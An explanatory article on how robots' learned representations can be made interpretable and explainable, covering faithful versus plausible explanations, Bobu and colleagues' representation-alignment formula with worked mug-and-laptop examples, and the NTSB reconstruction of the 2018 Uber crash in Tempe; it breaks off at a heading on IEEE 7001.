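# Making a robot's learned representation understandable to the people who work with it

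## What a robot's representation is, and who needs to understand it

A robot's representation is whatever the robot computes from its sensor readings and bases its decisions on. In a robot that learns, training produces much of the representation from data, and it may be a short list of named quantities or millions of unlabelled numbers. People near a robot have to judge what it will do next, when to step in, and whether anyone should use it. Researchers in human-robot interaction and explainable artificial intelligence study how to make representations understandable.

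### A robot arm, a mug and a laptop

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. This example is slightly adapted from one in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2024), a review of over 100 papers.

The robot arm's observations are its raw sensor readings, such as camera images, joint angles and perhaps the positions of objects. The person at the desk observes through eyes and ears. Neither can observe the complete state of the world. The robot computes its representation from its observations. The person does something comparable, attending to the mug's tilt and its distance from the laptop and ignoring the colour of the desk. The aspects the person attends to are the human representation of the task.

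A feature is a function that takes in observations and returns a single number measuring one aspect of the task, such as the mug's tilt in degrees. A robot with only a few features is fairly easy to understand because each number has a name. An embedding is also a list of numbers, but a network learns all the entries together, so a single entry need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Walker (2025) points out in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* that the only direct explanation of a learned decision may be a difference between vectors that mean nothing to the user.

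A reward function is a score over situations or behaviours that states what the robot should prefer. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum of features:

reward = − (w₁ × tilt) − (w₂ × closeness to the laptop) − (w₃ × length of the path)

Learning then means finding the weights, for instance from a person's demonstrations or corrections. If w₂ is large, the arm takes a detour around the laptop. If the designer forgot the laptop term and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the learning procedure can only attribute the push to tilt or path length, and may end up with weights that favour long routes in general.

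A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the robot perceives to what it does. A robot can learn one by imitating demonstrations directly, or by searching for the behaviour that scores highest on a learned reward. In end-to-end training, the designer specifies no steps between sensor readings and actions, so if the network represents anything like "distance to the laptop", it does so somewhere in its internal numbers. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction in words ("bring me the coffee") and outputs robot movements.

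### An explanation that is convincing and false

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a driving example to show how a network can learn the wrong cause without anyone noticing. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and its training error is low. It fails on the road because nobody presses the pedal first, so the light stays off. A second network with the same design drives well once the engineers mask the dashboard.

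The dashboard story is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They printed the previous action as a small symbol on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the network given this symbol matched held-out demonstrations better but scored worse when it played. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions fitted the recorded data better than one that did not, but it had about 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4, with wide error margins on both counts.

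Now suppose someone adds a component that writes explanations, trained on sentences that people wrote about driving. A safety driver taps the brake for a pedestrian, the light comes on, the network continues braking, and the screen shows "Braking because a pedestrian is crossing." Most passengers would accept this explanation because there is a pedestrian and the car is braking. But the explanation is false, because the network is responding to the light. An engineer could find this out by covering the light and watching the network stop braking.

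An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the behaviour, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess whether someone will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot check faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

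Evidence that an explanation helps people also doesn't show that it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answer. They also think a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable should be tested like any other. They don't expect anyone to find a perfectly faithful explanation, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

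There is still no settled way to make that measurement. Existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can change with the task and the model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Recent robot models have the same problem. *LM-X* (2026) describes a VLA that outputs, with each action, predictions about its progress, coming events and how widely its actions might vary. The paper warns that these readable signals could depend on accidental cues, such as camera motion or whether a hand is visible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning can also hide what drives an action.

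The vocabulary doesn't help, since authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg treat them as synonyms. For Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, which describes a draft engineering standard, explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, reserve interpretability for the inner workings of a model and explainability for communicating reasons. The usage here is close to theirs:

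- Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a system's workings from its own internal parts. The arm with three named weights has a lot of it.
- Explainability is the ability to give a person an account of why the system behaved as it did, whether or not its parts are readable. The car with the added text component has some of this and almost no interpretability, and its account happens to be unfaithful.
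- Transparency is the availability, to those entitled to it, of the information needed to understand and check a system. A manufacturer that gives its logs and test results to an inspector adds transparency even if the network stays unreadable.

### Mental models and warranted trust

Explanations matter mostly because people act on them. A person's mental model is their set of beliefs about how the robot works, which they use to predict what it will do. Someone who believes the arm avoids electronics will leave a phone on the desk. If the arm actually learned to avoid only large flat objects, the phone may get wet, even if the explanation seemed clear.

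There is a similar gap between trust and warranted trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, you can test this by making the system worse and seeing whether people trust it less. If their trust doesn't change, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. By this definition, trust in a perfectly good robot can still be unwarranted, and it does no harm only because the robot happens to deserve it. Likewise, distrust is warranted when the system's untrustworthiness causes it. Appropriate trust is a slightly wider idea, because *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows that someone may trust a system to the right degree without good evidence.

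So a good explanation will sometimes lower trust. Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, gives the example of a factory robot that tells its co-worker it can lift parts of up to 10 kg but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. Overtrust leads people to use a robot where they shouldn't, and undertrust leads them to leave a useful one idle. Trust should also vary by situation. A car with plenty of motorway data but little city data deserves more trust on motorways than in cities. Explanations may raise trust too much, since Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model.

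### Who has to understand

Winfield and colleagues list end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Walker sorts people by what they are doing, such as supervising the robot, working alongside it or changing its behaviour, and notes that one person at home may move through several of these roles quickly. For a learned representation, five kinds of people seem to matter most.

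| Who | What they ask | Time to take in an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person who teaches or uses the robot | Did it learn that I care about the laptop? What will it do if the mug slips? | Seconds to minutes |
| The co-worker or safety driver beside it | What is it about to do, and do I have to step in? | A second or two, sometimes less |
| The engineer | What caused this failure, and will my fix cause another? | Hours to days |
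| The certifier | What evidence shows that it is safe in the conditions it will meet? | Weeks to months |
| The accident investigator | What did it detect and decide just before the accident, and why? | Weeks to months, working from records |

The times are rough estimates based on the nature of each job, but they show that no single explanation can serve everyone. A paragraph of reasoning is useless to a safety driver with one second to react, and Walker counts badly timed alerts as a hazard in themselves. A certifier has time to read a great deal and needs to, because the evidence for a learning system may include where its training data came from and what it contains. An investigator depends on what the robot recorded at the time, and the law partly determines what it records.

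The best evidence on what ordinary users want to know comes from Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*. They showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group of questions, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot did ("What temperature did you cook the food at?"). Only 6.1% were about possible problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing or how it detects its own mistakes, but participants rated these the most important. Why-questions, the focus of most research on explainable robots, ranked second to last in importance.

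This fits the idea that people want explanations mainly to predict what the robot will do. But the study's participants watched clips that averaged 35 seconds, and only four of them had ever programmed a robot, so people who live with a robot or repair one may well ask for other things. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn designers that a language model answering such questions without access to the robot's logs may make the answers up.

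### What understanding costs

None of this is free. Learning efficiency, in the broad sense that matters here, is how little of four things a robot needs in order to learn a task:

- Robot data: the demonstrations, trials and recordings that training consumes. End-to-end methods can need thousands of demonstrations for each task, according to Bobu and colleagues.
- Human labelling and teaching time: the hours people spend naming features, marking examples and correcting the robot. A method can save robot data by using up more of these.
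- Lost task performance: how much worse the robot does the job than a less readable robot would.
- Computing time while the robot runs: strictly speaking this is not a cost of learning, but a method that saves on training may pay for it later. An arm that writes a paragraph before each movement can afford the delay better than a car can.

People who work on this have two opposed expectations about the effects of readable structure. Some expect it to restrict what a robot can learn. A designer who lists the features in advance will leave some out, and the robot then cannot represent them, while a network that receives the full camera image at least has the information in its input. On this view, making a representation understandable makes the robot less flexible and probably worse at its tasks. Bobu and colleagues write that added structure is "useful only if correct."

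The other expectation is that the right structure lets a robot learn from less data, because it doesn't have to discover that laptops matter and desk colours don't. The masked dashboard gives this a little support, since the network drove better with less information. But somebody had to know which part of the image to cover, and supplying that knowledge takes human effort.

Research outside robotics doesn't settle whether a representation that people can read helps or hurts a robot. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey, reports a U-shaped result for models that learn from only a few examples. Models whose representations were either very similar to human ones or very different from them could learn from much less data than those in between. The survey also reports that closer resemblance to people does not always improve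 performance. The effect on a particular robot therefore has to be tested on that robot, and the same four questions apply each time. Who has to understand the representation, and how long do they have? Is the explanation faithful to what caused the behaviour? Did people actually understand, judging by what they could predict or do afterwards? How much data, human time and computing did it require, and how much did it reduce performance?

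## A proposal that makes explainability one of four requirements

The review that supplied the mug example also proposes a standard for judging any robot's representation. Bobu and colleagues think many failures in robot learning come from a mismatch between what the robot represents and what the person cares about. They want researchers to work on that mismatch directly instead of hoping it will go away as the robot learns its task. They call a representation aligned if it matches the person's. They list four requirements for alignment, turn the list into a formula, and use both to compare the main types of representation. Explainability is the fourth requirement and the only one the formula leaves out, because they expect it to follow from the others.

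### The four requirements

1. The representation should capture everything that matters for the task. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for the amount of dust it collects. The highest-scoring behaviour is to dump the dust on the floor and sweep it up again. If the robot represents only the dust collected, no choice of weights can express that the floor should stay clean.
2. It should capture nothing irrelevant. The driving network that braked whenever the dashboard light came on failed this requirement.
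3. Teaching it should take the person little time and effort. Someone with endless patience could demonstrate the task in every home and for every user, and a large network could then learn from the recordings, but nobody has that patience.
4. People should be able to interpret it and get explanations from it. Bobu and colleagues give ethical, legal, safety and usability reasons for this. They want designers to build it in from the start, whereas many existing methods explain the robot's behaviour only afterwards.

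The requirements pull in different directions. Adding features helps with the first, but it can hurt the second and usually makes the third harder.

### The formula

The formula scores how well a robot's representation matches a person's:

alignment = − (smallest total squared error in recovering the person's features) − λ × (number of dimensions)

In the paper's symbols:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

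- s is a situation, or strictly a short history of states. The robot observes it as o_R and the person observes it as o_H.
- φ_R(o_R) is the list of numbers that the robot computes from its observations, and φ_H(o_H) is the list of features that the person attends to.
- F is a matrix of weights that translates the robot's numbers into the person's features. It is linear, so each translated feature is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers.
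- The double bars and the square measure the translation error. For each feature, you take the gap between the translated value and the person's value, square it, and add up the results. Σ_s then adds these errors over all situations.
- min_F means that the score uses the best possible translation.
- dim(Φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and λ is a price per number, which the designer sets.

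The error term covers the first requirement, and the penalty on size covers the second. F is linear because of the third. A flexible network might find the person's features in almost anything, including raw camera images, but the person would first have to label a huge number of examples. A linear translation has far fewer weights to fit, so it should need fewer labels.

Nobody can solve this formula directly, because searching over every possible representation is intractable, and Bobu and colleagues say they offer no practical solution. Nobody can observe a person's φ_H directly either. The robot can ask for labels, but Bobu and Peng had already warned in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) that labelling feature values is a burden and that people do it imprecisely. In the later paper, Bobu and colleagues calculated alignment scores on tasks with one to four correct features,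 all known in advance. So for now the formula is mostly useful for comparing methods.

The measure also applies to only one person at a time. For several people, the paper suggests combining all their features into one representation, aligning with each person separately, or starting with the combined representation and then specialising it for each person. An engineer or an accident investigator could in principle be one of those people, but they would probably want different features from the person at the desk, and each extra dimension adds another λ to the penalty.

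### Explainability "almost for free"

If the robot has learned a good translation, it can show the person pictures or clips of situations, each labelled with the robot's representation translated into the person's terms. A clip of the arm reaching across the desk might carry the label "mug level, laptop close." If the label is wrong, the person finds out before the robot spills coffee on the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore say that explainability comes "almost for free" once the person's representation is easy to recover, and they don't give it a term in the formula.

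The "almost" is needed because the person also has to understand the translation. A matrix of weights won't mean much to most users, so the paper calls for additional tools that turn it into language or pictures.

### Two representations with the same score

A tiny version of the mug task makes it possible to check this by hand. Let tilt be 0 for a level mug and 1 for a tilted one. Let distance be 0 when the mug is close to the laptop and 1 when it is far away. That gives four situations, and the person cares about exactly these two features. Here are five representations the robot might have:

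| The robot stores | Numbers stored | Smallest error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tilt, distance | 2 | 0 | −2λ |
| tilt + distance, tilt − distance | 2 | 0 | −2λ |
| tilt | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 − λ |
| tilt + 2 × distance | 1 | about 1.07 | −1.07 − λ |
| tilt, distance, desk colour | 3 | 0 | −3λ |

A robot that stores only tilt keeps no information about the laptop. F can multiply the tilt by a weight but cannot add a constant, so the best guess for distance is half the tilt. When the mug is level, the guess is 0, which is correct in one case and off by 1 in the other. When the mug is tilted, the guess is ½, which is off by ½ in both cases. The squared errors add up to 0 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5.

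The single number tilt + 2 × distance takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) in each of the four situations, so it contains everything the person cares about. A lookup table could recover both features from it, but a linear translation can't. If the formula allowed any kind of translation, this number would score −λ and beat the readable list. So the linear rule excludes some representations that people would find hard to read.

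But it doesn't exclude the scrambled pair, tilt + distance and tilt − distance. Half their sum is the tilt, and half their difference is the distance. The error is 0, and the scrambled pair gets the same score as the readable one, whatever λ is.

Suppose the arm's reward is −3 × tilt + 1 × distance. With the readable pair, an engineer can see from the weights that tilting is bad, that staying away from the laptop is good, and that tilt counts three times as much. With the scrambled pair, the same reward has the weights −1 and −2. The arm would behave identically with either pair, but the engineer could learn little from the second set of weights without first undoing the scrambling, which is quick for two numbers but could be very hard for five hundred.

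Other measures of this kind have similar blind spots. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another that does the reverse. A measure based on regression rates the two as identical, while representational similarity analysis, which compares the pattern of distances between situations in each system, rates them as very different. But this analysis wouldn't help in the mug example, because scrambling multiplies the straight-line distance between every pair of situations by √2, so the pattern stays the same.

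You could tighten F so that each of the person's features has to come from just one of the robot's numbers. The readable pair would still have an error of 0, and the scrambled pair would have an error of 1. But this rule would also penalise most embeddings, including ones that work well.

The choice of λ matters too. The formula discourages irrelevant features by penalising the robot that also stores desk colour by one extra λ. But if λ is above 1.5, storing tilt alone scores better than storing the readable pair, so the formula favours an arm that doesn't represent the laptop. Bobu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 when they recalculated earlier results with their formula. At that value, it takes 10,000 fewer numbers in the representation to offset one unit of squared error, so the penalty on irrelevant features was very light.

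### What a translation leaves open

The authors would probably reply that the scrambled robot also comes with a translation, so nobody has to look at the raw numbers. I think this is a good reply for the person at the desk, since both arms would show the same clips with the same labels.

However, the labels only show what someone can recover from the representation, not how the robot uses it. Suppose the arm's reward gives distance a weight of zero. The translation will still correctly label a clip "laptop close," and the arm will carry the mug straight over the keyboard. The label accurately describes the representation but would be unfaithful as an explanation of the behaviour. Some evidence suggests that large robot models also contain information they don't use. To find out whether the arm uses distance, an engineer would have to change the distance inside the representation and watch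 whether the arm moves differently.

A wrong label is also hard to diagnose. The robot may not represent the laptop at all, or it may represent it well but have a bad translation because the person labelled too few examples. A similar ambiguity arises with language models. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) separates the loss due to missing information from the losses due to restricted decision rules and poor fitting.

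The robot can sometimes detect that a feature is missing. If a person pushes the arm and nothing in the representation explains the push, the robot can lower its confidence and ask for help, but a clumsy push from an inexperienced user looks much the same. Bobu and Peng describe a worse case, which they call feature confusion. Suppose the arm has no laptop feature but has hundreds of others. One of them, perhaps the distance to the edge of the desk, may happen to fit a push away from the laptop, and the robot then would not ask for help. The person would have to push the arm in several different ways before no single explanation fitted every push. The labelled clips might not reveal the mistake either, because the translation cannot include "distance to the edge of the desk" if nobody has labelled it.

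It is also unclear whether people would understand the clips. Bobu and colleagues don't report testing this, and Bobu and Peng had noted that researchers had done less work on how a robot can show people what it has learned than on how people can communicate with the robot.

### Four types of representation and what they cost

The review sorts learned representations into four types. Raw observations, which the review calls the identity representation, go into the learning algorithm unchanged. Feature sets and embeddings are the two kinds of list described earlier. A graph stores things and the relations between them, such as "mug" and "desk" joined by "on top of." Embeddings have two rows in this table because whether people help to train them matters a lot.

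| Type | What it captures | What it costs | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything the sensors pick up, relevant or not | Very large and varied sets of demonstrations | No |
| Feature set | Whatever someone thought to include | Someone has to define or teach each feature | Yes |
| Embedding learned without human labels | Whatever helps with a practice task, such as reconstructing the camera image | The designer has to invent good practice tasks | Perhaps the designer can |
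| Embedding learned with human input | More of what people care about | Users spend time giving labels or doing tasks for the robot to learn from | Perhaps the designer can |
| Graph | The objects and relations someone included or the robot learned | Someone has to build and maintain it, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of objects | Yes |

The last column contains the judgements of Bobu and colleagues, which they didn't test on users. They rate graphs highly because an engineer can change one component of a graph and see what the robot does differently, which is the kind of test a faithful explanation needs.

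Methods meant to avoid the human effort often still require it at another stage. Meta-learning trains on many related tasks so that the robot needs little data for a new one. But the designer has to guess which tasks the robot will meet, which the paper describes as replacing hand-crafted features with hand-crafted sets of tasks. Embeddings learned without labels have a similar problem, because the designer has to choose the practice tasks used to learn them. Researchers have also tried compressing graphs into embeddings, which are quicker to learn but harder for people to interpret.

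Bobu and colleagues conclude from this that better structure improves alignment and therefore performance, but always takes more human effort. They have little measured evidence for this, since they found only three studies that measured alignment in a similar way, and none of the three included graph representations. In one, an embedding trained on a mix of people's task data and practice tasks was up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. In another, with a robot arm, embeddings learned without human labels were about as well aligned as raw observations or slightly worse. The third found that features taught by people cut the error to a third, unless the features were noisy.

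"Always" also seems too strong to me. Bobu and colleagues expect teaching the representation first to take less supervision overall, because several tasks can share it. Bobu and Peng had made the same proposal, to ask the person what matters before asking for demonstrations of particular tasks. A user who teaches the arm about laptops once doesn't have to teach it again for mugs, plates and watering cans. The extra effort may never be worthwhile for a robot that does one job, but it plausibly would be for a household robot with fifty.

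### Does a smaller representation work better?

The formula puts a price on size because extra numbers give the robot more chances to pick up irrelevant patterns. Bobu and colleagues suggest that researchers look for solutions among information bottleneck methods. These train a network to compress its input while keeping what it needs to predict some target. The network learns to minimise

β × (information kept about the input) − (information kept about the target)

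where a larger β means stronger compression.

In *IronMan*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this on robot arms. Their system starts from a network that generates video, which is useful because it has learned how scenes change over time. But its internal features also contain lighting, textures and other details that a robot arm mostly doesn't need. They inserted a bottleneck that passes on only 1,152 numbers, in 36 lists of 32. The part that chooses the arm's movements receives these numbers and the robot's own state. Training penalizes the bottleneck for passing on more detail than the movements require.

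Zhang and colleagues trained the system on ordinary simulated scenes and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes conditions such as camera angle, lighting and background. The robot succeeded in 79.1% of trials with the bottleneck and 73.4% without it. They then varied the size of the bottleneck and the strength of the penalty. Every setting they tried beat 73.4%, and intermediate settings did best. A bottleneck that was too narrow limited what the robot could represent, and one that was too wide seemed to let irrelevant detail back in.

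This supports the formula's basic structure, in which one term penalizes lost information and another penalizes excess. It gives less support to measuring excess by counting dimensions. When the researchers applied the penalty directly to the video features, without the component that first gathers information across space and time, success was 73.2%, no better than before. With that component but no penalty, success was only 74.3%, so the robot needed both. The gains were also uneven. Success with noisy camera images rose from 61.3% to 78.3%, while success with altered instructions fell slightly, from 93.2% to 92.7%.

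None of this makes the robot easier to understand. The 1,152 numbers have no names, and the training target was the robot's movements, so "relevant" here means relevant to moving the arm, not to a person. Zhang and colleagues publish encouraging pictures in which the network's attention stays close to the gripper and the object, but these cover only a handful of examples. In their experiments, they measured the robot's success and the stability of its movements, but did not test whether anyone could predict what it would do.

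### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The formula treats the person's representation as correct, but sometimes the robot's is better. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot that can see a useful tool hidden from the person, and another that knows how to use a tool in a way the person doesn't know about.

The formula handles both cases poorly. Suppose a stack of books hides a second laptop from the person but not from the arm's camera. The robot represents the mug as close to a laptop, while the person believes it is far from one. Under the formula, this counts as the robot's error. Or suppose a force sensor in the gripper detects that the mug's handle is coming loose. The person is thinking only about tilt and distance, so a robot that stores tilt, distance and the loose handle scores −3λ, the same as the robot that stores the desk colour.

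The paper deals with these cases separately from the formula. It suggests that the robot could teach the person with the same kind of labelled examples, and that the two could take turns until they share a representation good enough for the task. This should work for the hidden laptop, because the person already knows what "laptop close" means. Seeing that label on a scene with no visible laptop would give them a good reason to look behind the books.

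The loose handle is harder because the translation turns the robot's numbers into features the person already has, and "handle coming loose" isn't one of them. Someone would first have to notice that the robot's third number tracks something, work out what it is, and name it.

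## What accident investigators and the law require a robot to record and explain

Accident investigators have to work out what a robot acted on, using records that someone decided to keep before the accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car had stored its representation in enough detail for investigators to trace the failure in steps of a few tenths of a second. Most rules that standards bodies and legislators have written since then require less than that car recorded.

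### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened.

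The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other." It then predicted the object's path from its assigned goal and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary.

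Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It also could not assign a person the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
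| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are the rows below) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other several times | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
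| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To estimate how fast something is moving, you need at least two positions:

speed = (position now − earlier position) ÷ time between them

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no speed for her and treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up some history, it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. She walked from the turning lanes to the edge of the car's lane in about four seconds, and during that time the software never predicted a path into the car's lane.

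The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software first registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because the engineers worried about false alarms, the software suppressed braking for the first second of an emergency. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver was supposed to take over. But the software didn't alert the driver when the second began.

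If a crash was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard to soften an impact. Deceleration was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. With 1.2 seconds left, it was already too late. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Stopping in that distance from 44 mph takes a steady deceleration of about 1.8 m/s², roughly a quarter of the deceleration limit.

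The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### What the record explained

Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and a playback of the sensor information before the crash. Investigators used both to build their timeline. They could check the car's movements against the Volvo's factory recorders, but those held only 8 to 15 seconds of data. The factory module that would have recorded the Volvo's own collision-avoidance systems had no data on their operation during the trip because Uber's software had switched them off.

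The driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a recorder that stored only faults would not have helped explain the crash. The explanation came from the list of named, tracked objects. An investigator could see from the entry for 2.6 seconds before impact that the object's class had changed to "bicycle" and its history was gone, which explained why the predicted path was wrong.

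This explanation also seems faithful. The class was an input to the path prediction, and investigators knew from the design how a change of class affected the history. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This comparison resembles covering the dashboard light to see whether the network stops braking, but it is weaker evidence because the result came from Uber itself and Uber had changed several things at once. The new software could also predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and it no longer suppressed emergency braking, so we cannot tell from the result how much the lost history contributed by itself.

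The record also doesn't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, although investigators could read the classifier's output and follow everything that happened after it. The NTSB attributed the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects, which it expected any automated driving system to have.

### Why readability didn't prevent the crash

Uber's engineers could have read all of this before the crash, because their design specified that the system discarded an object's history when its class changed and that pedestrians had no goal of crossing between crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing there, and Uber trained them for it. The company knew about jaywalking, but its software had no way to represent it as a goal. The representation therefore failed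 Bobu and colleagues' first requirement, that it capture everything that matters for the task. Readability made that gap easier to find, but somebody still had to look for it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not managed the foreseeable risks of the software's limitations.

The safety driver had the least time to react and the least access to the car's representation. The tablet beside her displayed the route and the car's movement, and let her log unusual events. A better display would hardly have helped, because she was looking at a phone. An alert five seconds earlier might have helped, but if the car had sounded one every time it reclassified an object, drivers would probably have learned to ignore the alerts.

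Volvo's factory emergency braking, a much simpler system, might have saved Herzberg. A second system that braked would have helped her more than a readable list of objects. Volvo simulated the system in 20 variations of her movement, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But in an independent British test with a crash dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Uber had switched the system off partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's own.

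### What an end-to-end car would have left behind

If the car had used a single network trained end-to-end, with no list of objects, investigators would still have had the camera and lidar recordings, the car's speed and steering, and the network's outputs. If Uber had kept the exact version of the network, investigators could have run it again on the recorded images. They could have removed the bicycle from the images, or moved Herzberg to a crosswalk, and checked whether the network now braked. These tests reveal causes quite directly, but investigators have to think of each one first, and in Tempe the list of objects helped them find the right question.

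Between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph for a right turn at the next junction. Investigators knew the reason because the software had recorded the planned turn 3.6 seconds before impact. Without that record, they could have mistaken the slowing for a late reaction to Herzberg.

The investigators could also have tried to decode "pedestrian" from the network's internal numbers. But as with the mug, being able to decode a label doesn't show that the network uses it. Some newer systems name the concepts behind a manoeuvre or write out their reasons before they act. Those words would be useful in a record if they accurately reflected how the system made its decision.

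On the other hand, an end-to-end network might not have failed in this way. Herzberg's history disappeared because engineers had divided the work into steps and made one step depend on a class that kept changing. A network that receives a sequence of images has no rule for discarding the earlier ones when a label changes, so it might have learned to follow her movement without classifying her. But it might also have learned to rely on a cue as bad as the dashboard light, and nobody would have had a list to search for the mistake.

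Some developers now try to combine the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts pass learned embeddings to one another, so that engineers can train the whole model together. The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which the company uses to check the car's plans as it drives, run simulations and evaluate the driving. A separate validation layer checks each path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer can block paths that would break physical limits or traffic laws. It also argues that purely end-to-end systems risk failures whose causes are hard to understand. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of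 onboard software, as warning that even the best models "still hallucinate."

An investigator would have far more to examine in such a car than in a purely end-to-end one. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes written rationales among the model's intermediate outputs. But the embeddings also feed into the part of the model that generates the car's path, so the car could respond to something that only the embeddings contain, even if the list of objects is accurate.

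The validation layer avoids part of this problem, because a path that leads into a pedestrian is dangerous whatever the reason for it. But the layer can only check the path against what it has detected. If a checker in the Tempe car had relied on the car's own list of objects, it would have approved the plan until the last second or so, since the list placed Herzberg outside the car's path. A checker needs an independent way to detect what is on the road. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the two posts don't explain how separate its detection of objects is from the main model's.

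These are also Waymo's descriptions of its own product. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents the 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But neither post compares the model with and without its explicit outputs, so it is unclear how much safety these outputs add or how much computing time they take.

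### A flight recorder for robots

The Tempe investigators relied on a company that had recorded almost everything and handed it over, but the maker of a care-home robot may neither record such data nor share it. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Its draft standard describes a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor commands and the robot's control decisions, so that investigators can study accidents and near misses.

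How useful a recorder is depends on what counts as a control decision. In a robot with named objects and goals, the recorder can store something like "object 14 changed from vehicle to bicycle, history discarded." In an end-to-end robot, the only data between the images and the motor commands may be unlabelled numbers, and recording them does not make them readable.

### What IEEE 7001 means by a level of transparency

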